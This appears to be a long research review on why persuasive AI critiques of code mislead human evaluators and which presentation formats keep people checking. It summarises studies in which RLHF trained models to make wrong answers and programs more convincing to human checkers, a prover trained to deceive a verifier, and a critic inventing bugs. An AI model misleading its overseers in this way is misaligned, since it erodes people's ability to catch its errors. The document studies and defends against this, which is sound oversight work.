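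The best evidence is for the last step, in which the engineer never checks the integer type. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, among people who saw a wrong answer without sources, those who also saw an explanation were less than half as likely to write a follow-up question. People who do test programs tend to test them lightly. In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large integers. Overflow happens only with large integers. An engineer with the same habits would try a short list and learn nothing about the critique, because the program would work on a short list whether or not the critique was right.

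The engineer could reject the critique at any point. Someone who knows Python's integers well would object as soon as the critic mentioned 32 bits. The steps also overlap, because one well-written paragraph can produce the ease, the sense of completeness and the recognition together. Their combined effect may therefore be smaller than the separate experiments suggest.

### Whether the feeling of understanding tracks truth

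By this stage the bug makes sense to the engineer. Philosophers disagree about how much that feeling is worth as evidence.

Gopnik (1998), in *Explanation as Orgasm*, compared the satisfaction of finding an explanation to sexual pleasure. According to *The Development of Children's Causal Explanations*, the idea is that a drive to explain may have evolved because it generally helps people learn what causes what. Since the drive only has to help on average, a person can feel the satisfaction without having a true explanation, just as people can have sex without conceiving a child.

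Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that the feeling of having understood something often comes from two well-documented biases, and that it may prompt people to stop looking for other explanations. The philosopher Charles Peirce had written that people turn a good explanation back and forth "like a key in a lock" before accepting it. Trout replied that alchemists surely felt that their explanations fit too, and that Galen must have felt the same when he diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile.

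One bias is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, the same people remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been. After three to six months, 84% of them showed the bias.

Overconfidence can also make a false critique feel confirmed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about common causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that each answer was right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

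Trout also suggests tricking a colleague by saying that any one bystander is more likely to help a person in trouble when many others are present. The colleague will explain why this is obvious, although the experiments found the opposite. The engineer is in much the same position, having heard of a result and easily seen why it would occur. Trout offers the trick as an illustration and gives no figures for how often it works.

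This evidence shows that confidence is a poor guide, but not a worthless one. The people who gave the longest odds were right more often than those who gave odds of 100 to 1. A list of famous errors also doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out the ordinary explanations that people get right every day, such as why the floor is wet. Trout acknowledges that the feeling has accompanied some very secure explanations, including Darwin's account of natural selection.

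In *Making sense of understanding*, de Regt (2004) answered that understanding does matter to knowledge and that Trout had dismissed it. Trout responded in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had fundamentally misread the proposal.

Stephen Grimm defended the feeling of understanding more cautiously in a 2009 chapter. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009), the introduction to the same book, summarises his defence as "conditional reliability". People tend to feel that they understand something when it fits with their other beliefs, so the feeling is about as trustworthy as those beliefs are accurate. A person can therefore test the feeling by reviewing those beliefs.

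A later paper, *Understanding and Transparency* (Grimm, 2015), describes experiments in which children of two or three worked out which blocks made a machine play music. People are evidently good at finding some causes from an early age. But Grimm also argues that nobody can tell by reflection alone whether a causal picture is accurate. At most, a person can tell that an inference would be reliable if the information behind it were accurate and representative.

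Grimm's account fits the engineer well. The engineer's beliefs about Java are true, and the feeling that this line has a bug would be right in a Java program. The engineer has the same feeling about the Python program, where there is no bug. The useful response is to identify which belief the feeling depends on and check whether that belief holds for this program. Trout's argument gives the engineer a reason to be suspicious in general but less idea of where to look.

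The other contributors to the book were also divided. Peter Lipton thought the feeling could guide scientists towards good explanations. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, thought it made them overrate what they understood. De Regt and colleagues report Ylikoski's suggestion that peer review and written models developed partly to guard against this, because they let others examine an idea that feels right to its author.

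Nguyen (2021), in *The seductions of clarity*, is more concerned with when people stop thinking. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need some sign that they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they keep going while they feel confused and stop when the matter feels clear. A misleading account therefore only has to feel clear enough that the reader stops before reaching its flaws. Its author also has an advantage over an honest one, who must fit the explanation to the facts even when that makes it less clear.

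Trout argues that people should rely on prediction and testing instead of the feeling of understanding. Nguyen answers that this may suit a scientific community working over generations, but people with limited time still need a quick way to decide when to stop inquiring. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use. An institution may adopt such scores for good administrative reasons, with no intent to deceive, and still leave people with an exaggerated sense of clarity.

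Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. It predicts the drop in follow-up questions that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found, but people may also ask fewer questions because an explanation has already answered some of them.

Nguyen adds that mistakes persist longest where no obvious failure exposes them. A bad theory of bridge-building is exposed when bridges fall down, but a bad theory of morality produces no such obvious failure. The overflow critique can be refuted with a single calculation, whereas a mistaken complaint that a physics paper omits important details is harder to expose.

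### How far a cue should change belief

Probability theory offers a way to say how much an evaluator should trust a feature of a critique. Call any such feature a cue. One cue is polish, meaning clear prose, correct terminology and a mechanism that seems complete. The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of true critiques with the cue / share of false critiques with the cue

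Bayes' rule then gives the new odds that a critique is true:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical set of critiques from one critic, 30% are true, so the odds that a given critique is true are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If polish is equally common in true and false critiques, its likelihood ratio is 1, and a polished critique still has a 30% chance of being true. But if an evaluator wrongly treats polish as four times as common in true critiques as in false ones, the odds become 30/70 × 4, or about 1.71. The evaluator's probability then more than doubles, from 30% to 63%, even though polish carries no information about whether the critique is true.

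Trying to reproduce the flaw can give much stronger evidence. Suppose reproduction succeeds for 80% of true critiques and 2% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 40. Out of 1,000 critiques, the results would be as follows.

| | True critiques | False critiques | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All critiques | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Reproduction succeeds | 240 | 14 | 94% |
| Reproduction fails | 60 | 686 | 8% |

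A test can miss a real flaw that appears only under unusual conditions, such as Bloch's bug, which required a billion-element array. It can also seem to confirm a false critique if the test is faulty or the program fails for another reason. Either result is still informative, and a failed reproduction, for example, lowers the probability that the critique is correct from 30% to 8%.

An engineer who feels a little more convinced by each cue in a critique may be counting the same evidence several times, because the cues can share a cause. Suppose that clear prose, technical terms and a plausible history each have a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three were independent, the combined ratio would be 8 and the probability would rise from 30% to 77%. But if all three come from the same skill at writing, so that a critique has either all of them or none, the combined ratio is still 2 and the probability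 rises only to 46%.

Good explanations are often true, so evaluators have reason to be impressed by them. A critic describing a real bug can take the details from the program, while a critic inventing one has to make the details fit. How much a polished explanation should raise an evaluator's confidence depends on how much more often the critic writes one for a true critique than for a false one. If it writes them for 80% of its true critiques and 20% of its false ones, the likelihood ratio is 4, and an evaluator who gave the critique a 30% chance of being true should now give it 63%. A developer can estimate this ratio by having the critic review programs whose flaws are already known.

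That number describes one critic on one kind of work. An evaluator may have learned from textbooks and colleagues, rather than from this critic, that clear explanations are usually right. Nguyen cites a Bayesian analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who concluded that fluency is a good guide to truth when most of the statements a person encounters are true. A critic that is right 30% of the time doesn't meet that condition, though everyday reading may.

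Even a cue with a ratio of 4 leaves the evaluator wrong more than a third of the time, so a quick test would still be worth running. The engineer can choose one by asking what must be true of this program for the first step of the explanation to hold. In this case, its integers must have a fixed size.

### Critics rewarded for being believed

A carefully measured likelihood ratio can become out of date if the critic changes. Suppose again that a single draft comes out polished for 80% of true critiques and 20% of false ones. Now the critic writes ten drafts of each critique and submits the most polished. Almost every true critique will be polished, but so will 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the false ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.12, and a polished critique has a 32% chance of being true, though an evaluator using the old ratio will still put it at 63%.

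This calculation assumes the drafts are independent. Real drafts of the same critique would resemble one another, so the cue would weaken more slowly. It can weaken without anyone intending to mislead the evaluator, and the true critiques also become clearer.

Training a model to win approval creates similar pressure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to rate highly. Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes wrong outputs more convincing. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote Python programs.

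Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write tests. The table shows how often each group accepted wrong outputs on problems the model got wrong both before and after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
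| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all outputs, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, at 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

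Wen and colleagues also found that, before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. In one case it began by defending one option and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Contradictions had helped evaluators spot wrong answers. Training made them rarer, so consistency became a weaker sign that an answer was correct.

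The wrong programs changed in a similar way. They became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem rather than for human approval. They had seen that evaluators relied on simple tests, and a model trained this way will naturally do well with people who check in the same way. The general chatbot ratings are a better example of ordinary training, because users gave them for other purposes. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than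 the training method.

The models were small, even for 2024, and they produced answers and programs, not critiques. CriticGPT, from the same year, is a closer example because it wrote critiques. Its reward depended only partly on being right, because the programmers who ranked its critiques knew about the planted bugs but had to judge its other claims for themselves. That may help explain why it invented more bugs than human reviewers did.

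Deng and colleagues compared AI reviewers and found that clarity and correctness do not always go together in newer critics, but their comparison does not show that rewards are the cause. Replacing human raters with an AI judge would not necessarily avoid the problem. The judge that Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested accepted over a third of the criticisms that two scientists had both rejected, so it would have rewarded some false critiques as well as true ones.

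Measuring how often people act on critiques carries the same risk. If a developer trained a critic to raise the share of comments that lead programmers to change their code, every false confirmation that led to a change would count as a success. Subtracting a penalty for incorrect comments, as Trębacz and colleagues do, would help only if someone identified the incorrect ones.

### A direct test

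An experiment could measure the effect by having evaluators judge true and false critiques, with each critique written in a plain and an elaborate version. The elaborate version would add a mechanism, technical terms and background, but nothing that an evaluator could check against the program. The researchers would have to remove the prediction of a midpoint of −1 from the overflow critique, because that prediction is evidence.

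The true and false critiques should also be as alike as possible. The overflow critique is false of the Python program but true of the same algorithm in Java with 32-bit integers, so almost the same text could be used for both. Any difference in acceptance would then come from the evaluator's knowledge of the program, not the quality of the writing.

Each evaluator should see both true and false critiques, all in the same style, because an evaluator who works with one critic usually sees only one style. Photographs, brain images and easy wording have more influence when people can compare them with something plainer. The researchers would record acceptance of true critiques as well as false ones, to calculate discrimination and the acceptance threshold separately.

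The number of judgements depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise in false confirmations from 30% to 40%, this gives 353 judgements per group. A slightly different version of the formula gives 356, so about 355 is a reasonable target. Four groups of that size, one for each combination of true or false and plain or elaborate, make 1,420 judgements in total.

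| False confirmations, plain | False confirmations, elaborate | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | about 355 |
| 30% | 35% | about 1,375 |
| 30% | 33% | about 3,760 |

A rise of ten points may be optimistic. On a normal scale it is 0.27 standard deviations, close to the effect of irrelevant neuroscience on satisfaction when each person saw only one version. The effect on agreement was 0.09, which would raise 30% to only about 33%. In three of the experiments on AI advice, written explanations increased errors by four to seven points when the advice was wrong. An experiment with 355 judgements per group could easily miss effects of that size, so a null result would not show that elaboration is harmless.

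A larger sample is also needed to show that elaboration makes people worse at telling true critiques from false ones. If acceptance of true critiques stays at 80% while false confirmations rise from 30% to 40%, showing that the two changes differ would take about 605 judgements per group.

These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but one person's judgements tend to resemble one another. If each evaluator judges m critiques of one kind, and the correlation between that person's judgements is r, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 355 judgements become about 675, from 68 people. The experiment would also need many different critiques, because in the neuroscience research the findings that people were asked to explain mattered about as much as the quality of the explanations.

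The researchers should let evaluators run the program, and should record whether they do and which inputs they try. If elaboration makes people run fewer tests, that would support Nguyen's idea that clarity ends inquiry. If people test just as much but still accept more false critiques, the problem would more likely be which tests they choose or how they interpret the results.

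## Ways of presenting critiques that keep people checking, from 2021

Developers may not be able to stop a critic from writing persuasively, but they can decide what the evaluator sees and when. A good presentation of AI help should make people more accurate when the AI is right, and no less accurate than they would be alone when it is wrong. Few of the methods researchers have tried do both. Nearly all the experiments used AI answers or verdicts rather than critiques, so applying their results here takes some guesswork.

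### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements so that people think them through. Hospitals use checklists for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the first forcing design, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

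When the AI was wrong, 49% of people working without it picked the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those using the ordinary designs and 27% of those using the forcing designs. When the AI was right, judging from the published averages, the figures were roughly 40% without it, 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing therefore prevented almost half of the harm from wrong advice and lowered accuracy only slightly when the advice was right, but people still did much worse with a wrong AI than with none.

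The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than simply waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose the most popular design could easily choose a bad one.

Later research suggests that having people answer before they see an AI's assessment gives limited protection against its errors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain judge three criminal cases from witness statements. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the assessment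 and had to confirm or change their answer. At that point, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of those who had seen the assessment from the start, and the difference was not significant.

Few people adopted the AI's mistake outright. When they confirmed or changed its assessment, 25 of the 150 agreed with it, 58 gave the right answer, and the remaining 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. An engineer might likewise move partway toward a false critique, from "this line is fine" to "this line might have a bug", and then change the line to be safe.

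In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessment moved about halfway towards the AI's suggestion on average, whether it would make their assessment better or worse. The effect was stronger under time pressure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

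More encouragingly, clinicians in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* rarely abandoned a correct first diagnosis after seeing the AI's. The AI alone was right about 77% of the time, probably more often than a critic would be where real flaws are rare.

Answering first can also make people reject good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews research in which experts who decided first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% overall, not significantly higher than the 82% scored by those who gave their own first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage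 points higher.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's answers seemed to follow the doctors' in the group where doctors answered first. These doctors pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI did this despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An evaluator who wants an independent critique should therefore not show the critic the first judgement.

A first judgement also gives the evaluator no new information about the work. An engineer who has read the binary search program and thought it correct can still find the overflow story convincing, because they may not have thought about integer types on the first reading. Some kinds of preparation may be more useful than a judgement alone. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment, for example, having people write their own explanations roughly halved the appeal of jargon.

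### Search results and quotations without a verdict

Another approach is to show people what the AI found without its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people checking sentences that the company's Gemini chatbot had written.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for material that supported or contradicted each one, and selected word-for-word quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

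The fact-checker was right about 88% of the time overall, more often than the people were, so the main analysis used only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about 60% of the time on these, less often than people working alone. Explanations were more likely to mislead on these sentences than on the full set, so they better represent a critic that is often wrong.

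There were ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without AI help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw two reports that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives the share of correct judgements for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the published averages. In the last two rows, a judgement that matched the AI's verdict counts as accepting that verdict, whether or not the person had seen it.

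| | No AI help | Search results and quotations | The same, with reasoning and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
| AI wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% | about 45% |
| All sentences | 67.3% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| Threshold, c | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.60 |

Search results and quotations were the only display that helped people when the AI was right and did them no harm when it was wrong. They mostly improved people's ability to tell whether the AI was right. Adding the reasoning and verdicts undid much of that improvement and made people more likely to agree with the AI.

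People who saw only the search results, without the selected quotations, did no better than people without help. Selecting quotations therefore seemed to help, perhaps because it saved people from reading through pages of results. If the AI misread sound quotations and gave a wrong verdict, people could still reach the right answer from those quotations.

The AI's verdict was most harmful when shown with other information. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with a confidence score, or with the reasoning and quotations, did significantly worse than the unassisted group. The decline was not significant for people who saw the verdict alone. Everyone who received help had read several warnings that it could be misleading, which evidently did not prevent overreliance.

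Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate than unassisted people when the AI was wrong.

The evidence that quotations help is weaker than the evidence that verdicts harm. The researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group, so one could fairly easily appear to raise overall accuracy by chance. With the bonus, people with search results and quotations scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, but the difference was not significant.

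The benefit also disappeared in a later round, when many of the participants had more practice at checking facts. On the same 280 sentences, people without help scored 74.1%, and search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. People who saw everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than people without help.

This result matters for professional evaluators, who get plenty of practice. A display that helps a new reviewer might be useless or harmful to the same reviewer a few months later, and a company that tested it only once would not notice. But the practised raters were ordinary online workers, and specialists might respond differently.

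The fact-checker looked for material on both sides, but a critic's job is to find flaws, so its quotations will tend to support the claim that there is a flaw. Removing the explanation and verdict would therefore leave an evaluator with a one-sided selection of quotations.

### Explanations next to the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), explanations did not significantly increase overreliance when people could easily open the evidence behind them. Developers may therefore not need to leave explanations out to keep the benefit of evidence.

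The 208 participants each considered eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. They saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents on the same screen. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither. Both kinds of explanation referred to particular passages in the documents. Participants then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

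People who read an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% of the right verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones. Without an explanation, the figures were 72.8% and 35.5%. With an explanation of uncertainty, they were 71.4% and 32.1%. None of the differences between groups was significant.

Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to evidence make it easier to spot bad reasoning. Some participants reported finding errors by comparing the explanations with the evidence. But every group could open the documents, so the experiment does not show that the documents prevented overreliance. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The four-point increase for wrong verdicts is close to what Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found when they added explanations to answers without sources.

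The most useful result may be that almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened a document. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, most participants never clicked a link to a source. Putting the material on the same screen probably helped, although the task also differed. A critique of a program could likewise show the relevant lines and the definitions they depend on, so the evaluator does not have to look for them.

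Explanations still reduced checking. Only 55% to 57% of participants opened all the documents when given an explanation, compared with 83% without one. This did little measurable harm when the documents were short. Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could mislead people by choosing convenient passages, and that this may be harder to detect in longer or more complicated documents.

Evidence can also impress people for poor reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some participants looked for other signs of reliability and found documents with statistics more credible. A critic that quotes a precise figure might also seem more credible, even if the figure is irrelevant to the flaw.

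### Candidate answers and divided tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested two other formats on questions ranging from science problems to transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. (This is not the group that studied skin conditions.) They used GPT-5-mini and focused on questions where the model was least confident.

In the first format, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's main answer was right. The 5.3-point rise when it was wrong was not statistically significant.

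The researchers call this pattern overreliance, but the format helped people when the AI was right, and when it was wrong they did not do measurably worse than they had alone. The second answer may be part of the reason, since it was sometimes right when the first was wrong. But people tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

The next table compares several formats by how much they changed accuracy, in percentage points, relative to people working without AI.

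| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once (Buçinca and colleagues) | about +32 | −41 |
| Forcing designs (Buçinca and colleagues) | about +27 | −22 |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8 | +2.5 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | +15 | about −17 |
| Two candidate answers (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) | +17 | +5 |

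The experiments used different tasks, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. But in each of the first two experiments, the format that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. A developer's choice of format should therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong. At 60% accuracy, reasoning and verdicts gave people a smaller overall benefit than quotations alone, but they would have given a larger one if the AI had been right 90% of the time and the effects had stayed the same.

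For critiques, offering two candidate answers might mean showing the evaluator two accounts of the same line of code, one in which it has a bug and one in which it does not. The evaluator would at least learn that there was another possibility. But if people favor whichever account they see first, the developer would have to vary the order.

The second format divided each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini wrote about nine subtasks per question, answered them, and passed the ones it was unsure of to a person. It then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required a web search. It fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on transcripts that might involve deception. Each figure comes from a small number of questions.

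The deception transcripts show how dividing a task can go wrong. For one conversation about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could answer every subtask correctly and still be no closer to knowing whether the AI was deceptive.

The overflow critique could fail in the same way. A critic might ask whether the sum of two large bounds can exceed 2,147,483,647, whether a 32-bit integer would then become negative, and whether it would still be negative after halving. The answer to each question is yes, but the critique is wrong because this program doesn't use 32-bit integers, which the critic didn't ask about. An evaluator should therefore write some of the questions, or at least ask what the critic has assumed.

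### Debates and solutions written for checking

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides between them. This is meant to give each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw two opposing reports had a simple version of this setup.

The opposing reports neither caused overreliance nor helped. People who saw them scored 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for people without help, and the two groups did not differ significantly whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong. People who saw the reports may have ignored them, since they were twice as long as any other display. The result contrasts with the exam problems in which arguments for and against an answer seemed to help people judge it.

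This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides and neither report included a response to the other. Earlier studies reviewed by Jain and colleagues found that debate helped when the AIs had information the judge lacked, but gave little benefit otherwise. Further rounds of argument did not improve the result.

Debate between AIs should help an engineer who does not know how Python stores integers. If one AI wrongly assumed 32-bit integers, a second could reply that Python integers grow as needed, and the engineer could confirm this in seconds. But debate would not correct the mistake if both AIs made it, however long they argued.

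Developers can also train the AI to write things that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, sometimes for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool.

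People with limited time also became better at judging the solutions that the prover wrote in its helpful role, but worse at judging the ones it wrote to deceive. The training made correct solutions easier to check and wrong solutions more convincing, so its value depends on knowing which role the model is playing. School mathematics is also a favourable case, because every problem has a definite answer that can be used to train the verifier.

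### Asking for a reproduction that runs

Explanations are most likely to help when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For many bugs, the easiest check is to run a reproduction, a short piece of code that makes the program fail. A developer could require the critic to include one with every critique.

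The usual form is a test that fails on the current program and passes once someone has made the recommended change. For the overflow critique, the critic might offer this:

```python
def test_large_positions():
    n = 2**32
    assert binary_search(range(n), n - 1) == n - 1
```

The search has to add bounds whose sum is well over the 32-bit limit, so the test should fail if the critic is right. The test passes, and even an evaluator who knows nothing about integer types can see that the critic's prediction was wrong.

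The recommended change makes no difference in Python, so no test of the function's results can fail before the change and pass after it. Requiring such a test would block this false critique, however well the critic explained it.

The evaluator's own system should run the test, because if the critic reports the output, that is just another claim to check. The longer critique already includes the claim that the midpoint "evaluates to −1", worded as if someone had tried it. The system should also run the test in isolation, since code from an unreliable source could do damage.

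The test must call the unmodified program. A critic could set `lo` and `hi` to 32-bit NumPy integers, copy the midpoint line and get −1. That code overflows, but it doesn't reproduce a bug in the program, because the function sets its own bounds to `0` and `len(a) - 1`, which are ordinary Python integers even if `a` is a NumPy array. An evaluator who saw only the −1 might take it as proof of a bug.

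A successful reproduction can also mislead, because it shows what a program does when the dispute may be over what the program should do, as with the long QEMU report. The evaluator needs a reason to expect different behaviour, such as a sentence in the program's documentation.

Critics could also learn to meet the requirement without finding real flaws, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. A critic rewarded for every failing test might write tests with incorrect expected outputs. An evaluator would then have to check the test, although a few lines of code are usually easier to check than a page of explanation.

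Some real flaws are hard to test for. Bloch's bug appeared only with an enormous array, and other bugs appear only when two operations overlap or on equipment the evaluator doesn't have. An evaluator also can't run a scientific paper to show that it omits an important comparison. In these cases, the critic could supply something else to check, such as the passage where the comparison should appear or a prediction that a specialist could test. But quotations can be selective, as they were in the criticism of the air pollution study.

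If evaluators rejected every critique that lacked a reproduction, they would reject some true critiques along with the false ones. In the earlier invented example, reproduction failed for 60 of the 300 true critiques. Evaluators therefore need a third verdict, "not confirmed", for claims that nobody has managed to test. The program would then stay unchanged for now, but evaluators would not be declaring it sound.

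People may be reluctant to use that verdict when an AI sounds sure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them withhold judgement more often, but still less often than people who got no advice. A review system could mark every critique "not confirmed" by default and require an engineer to attach a test or other evidence before marking the flaw as real.
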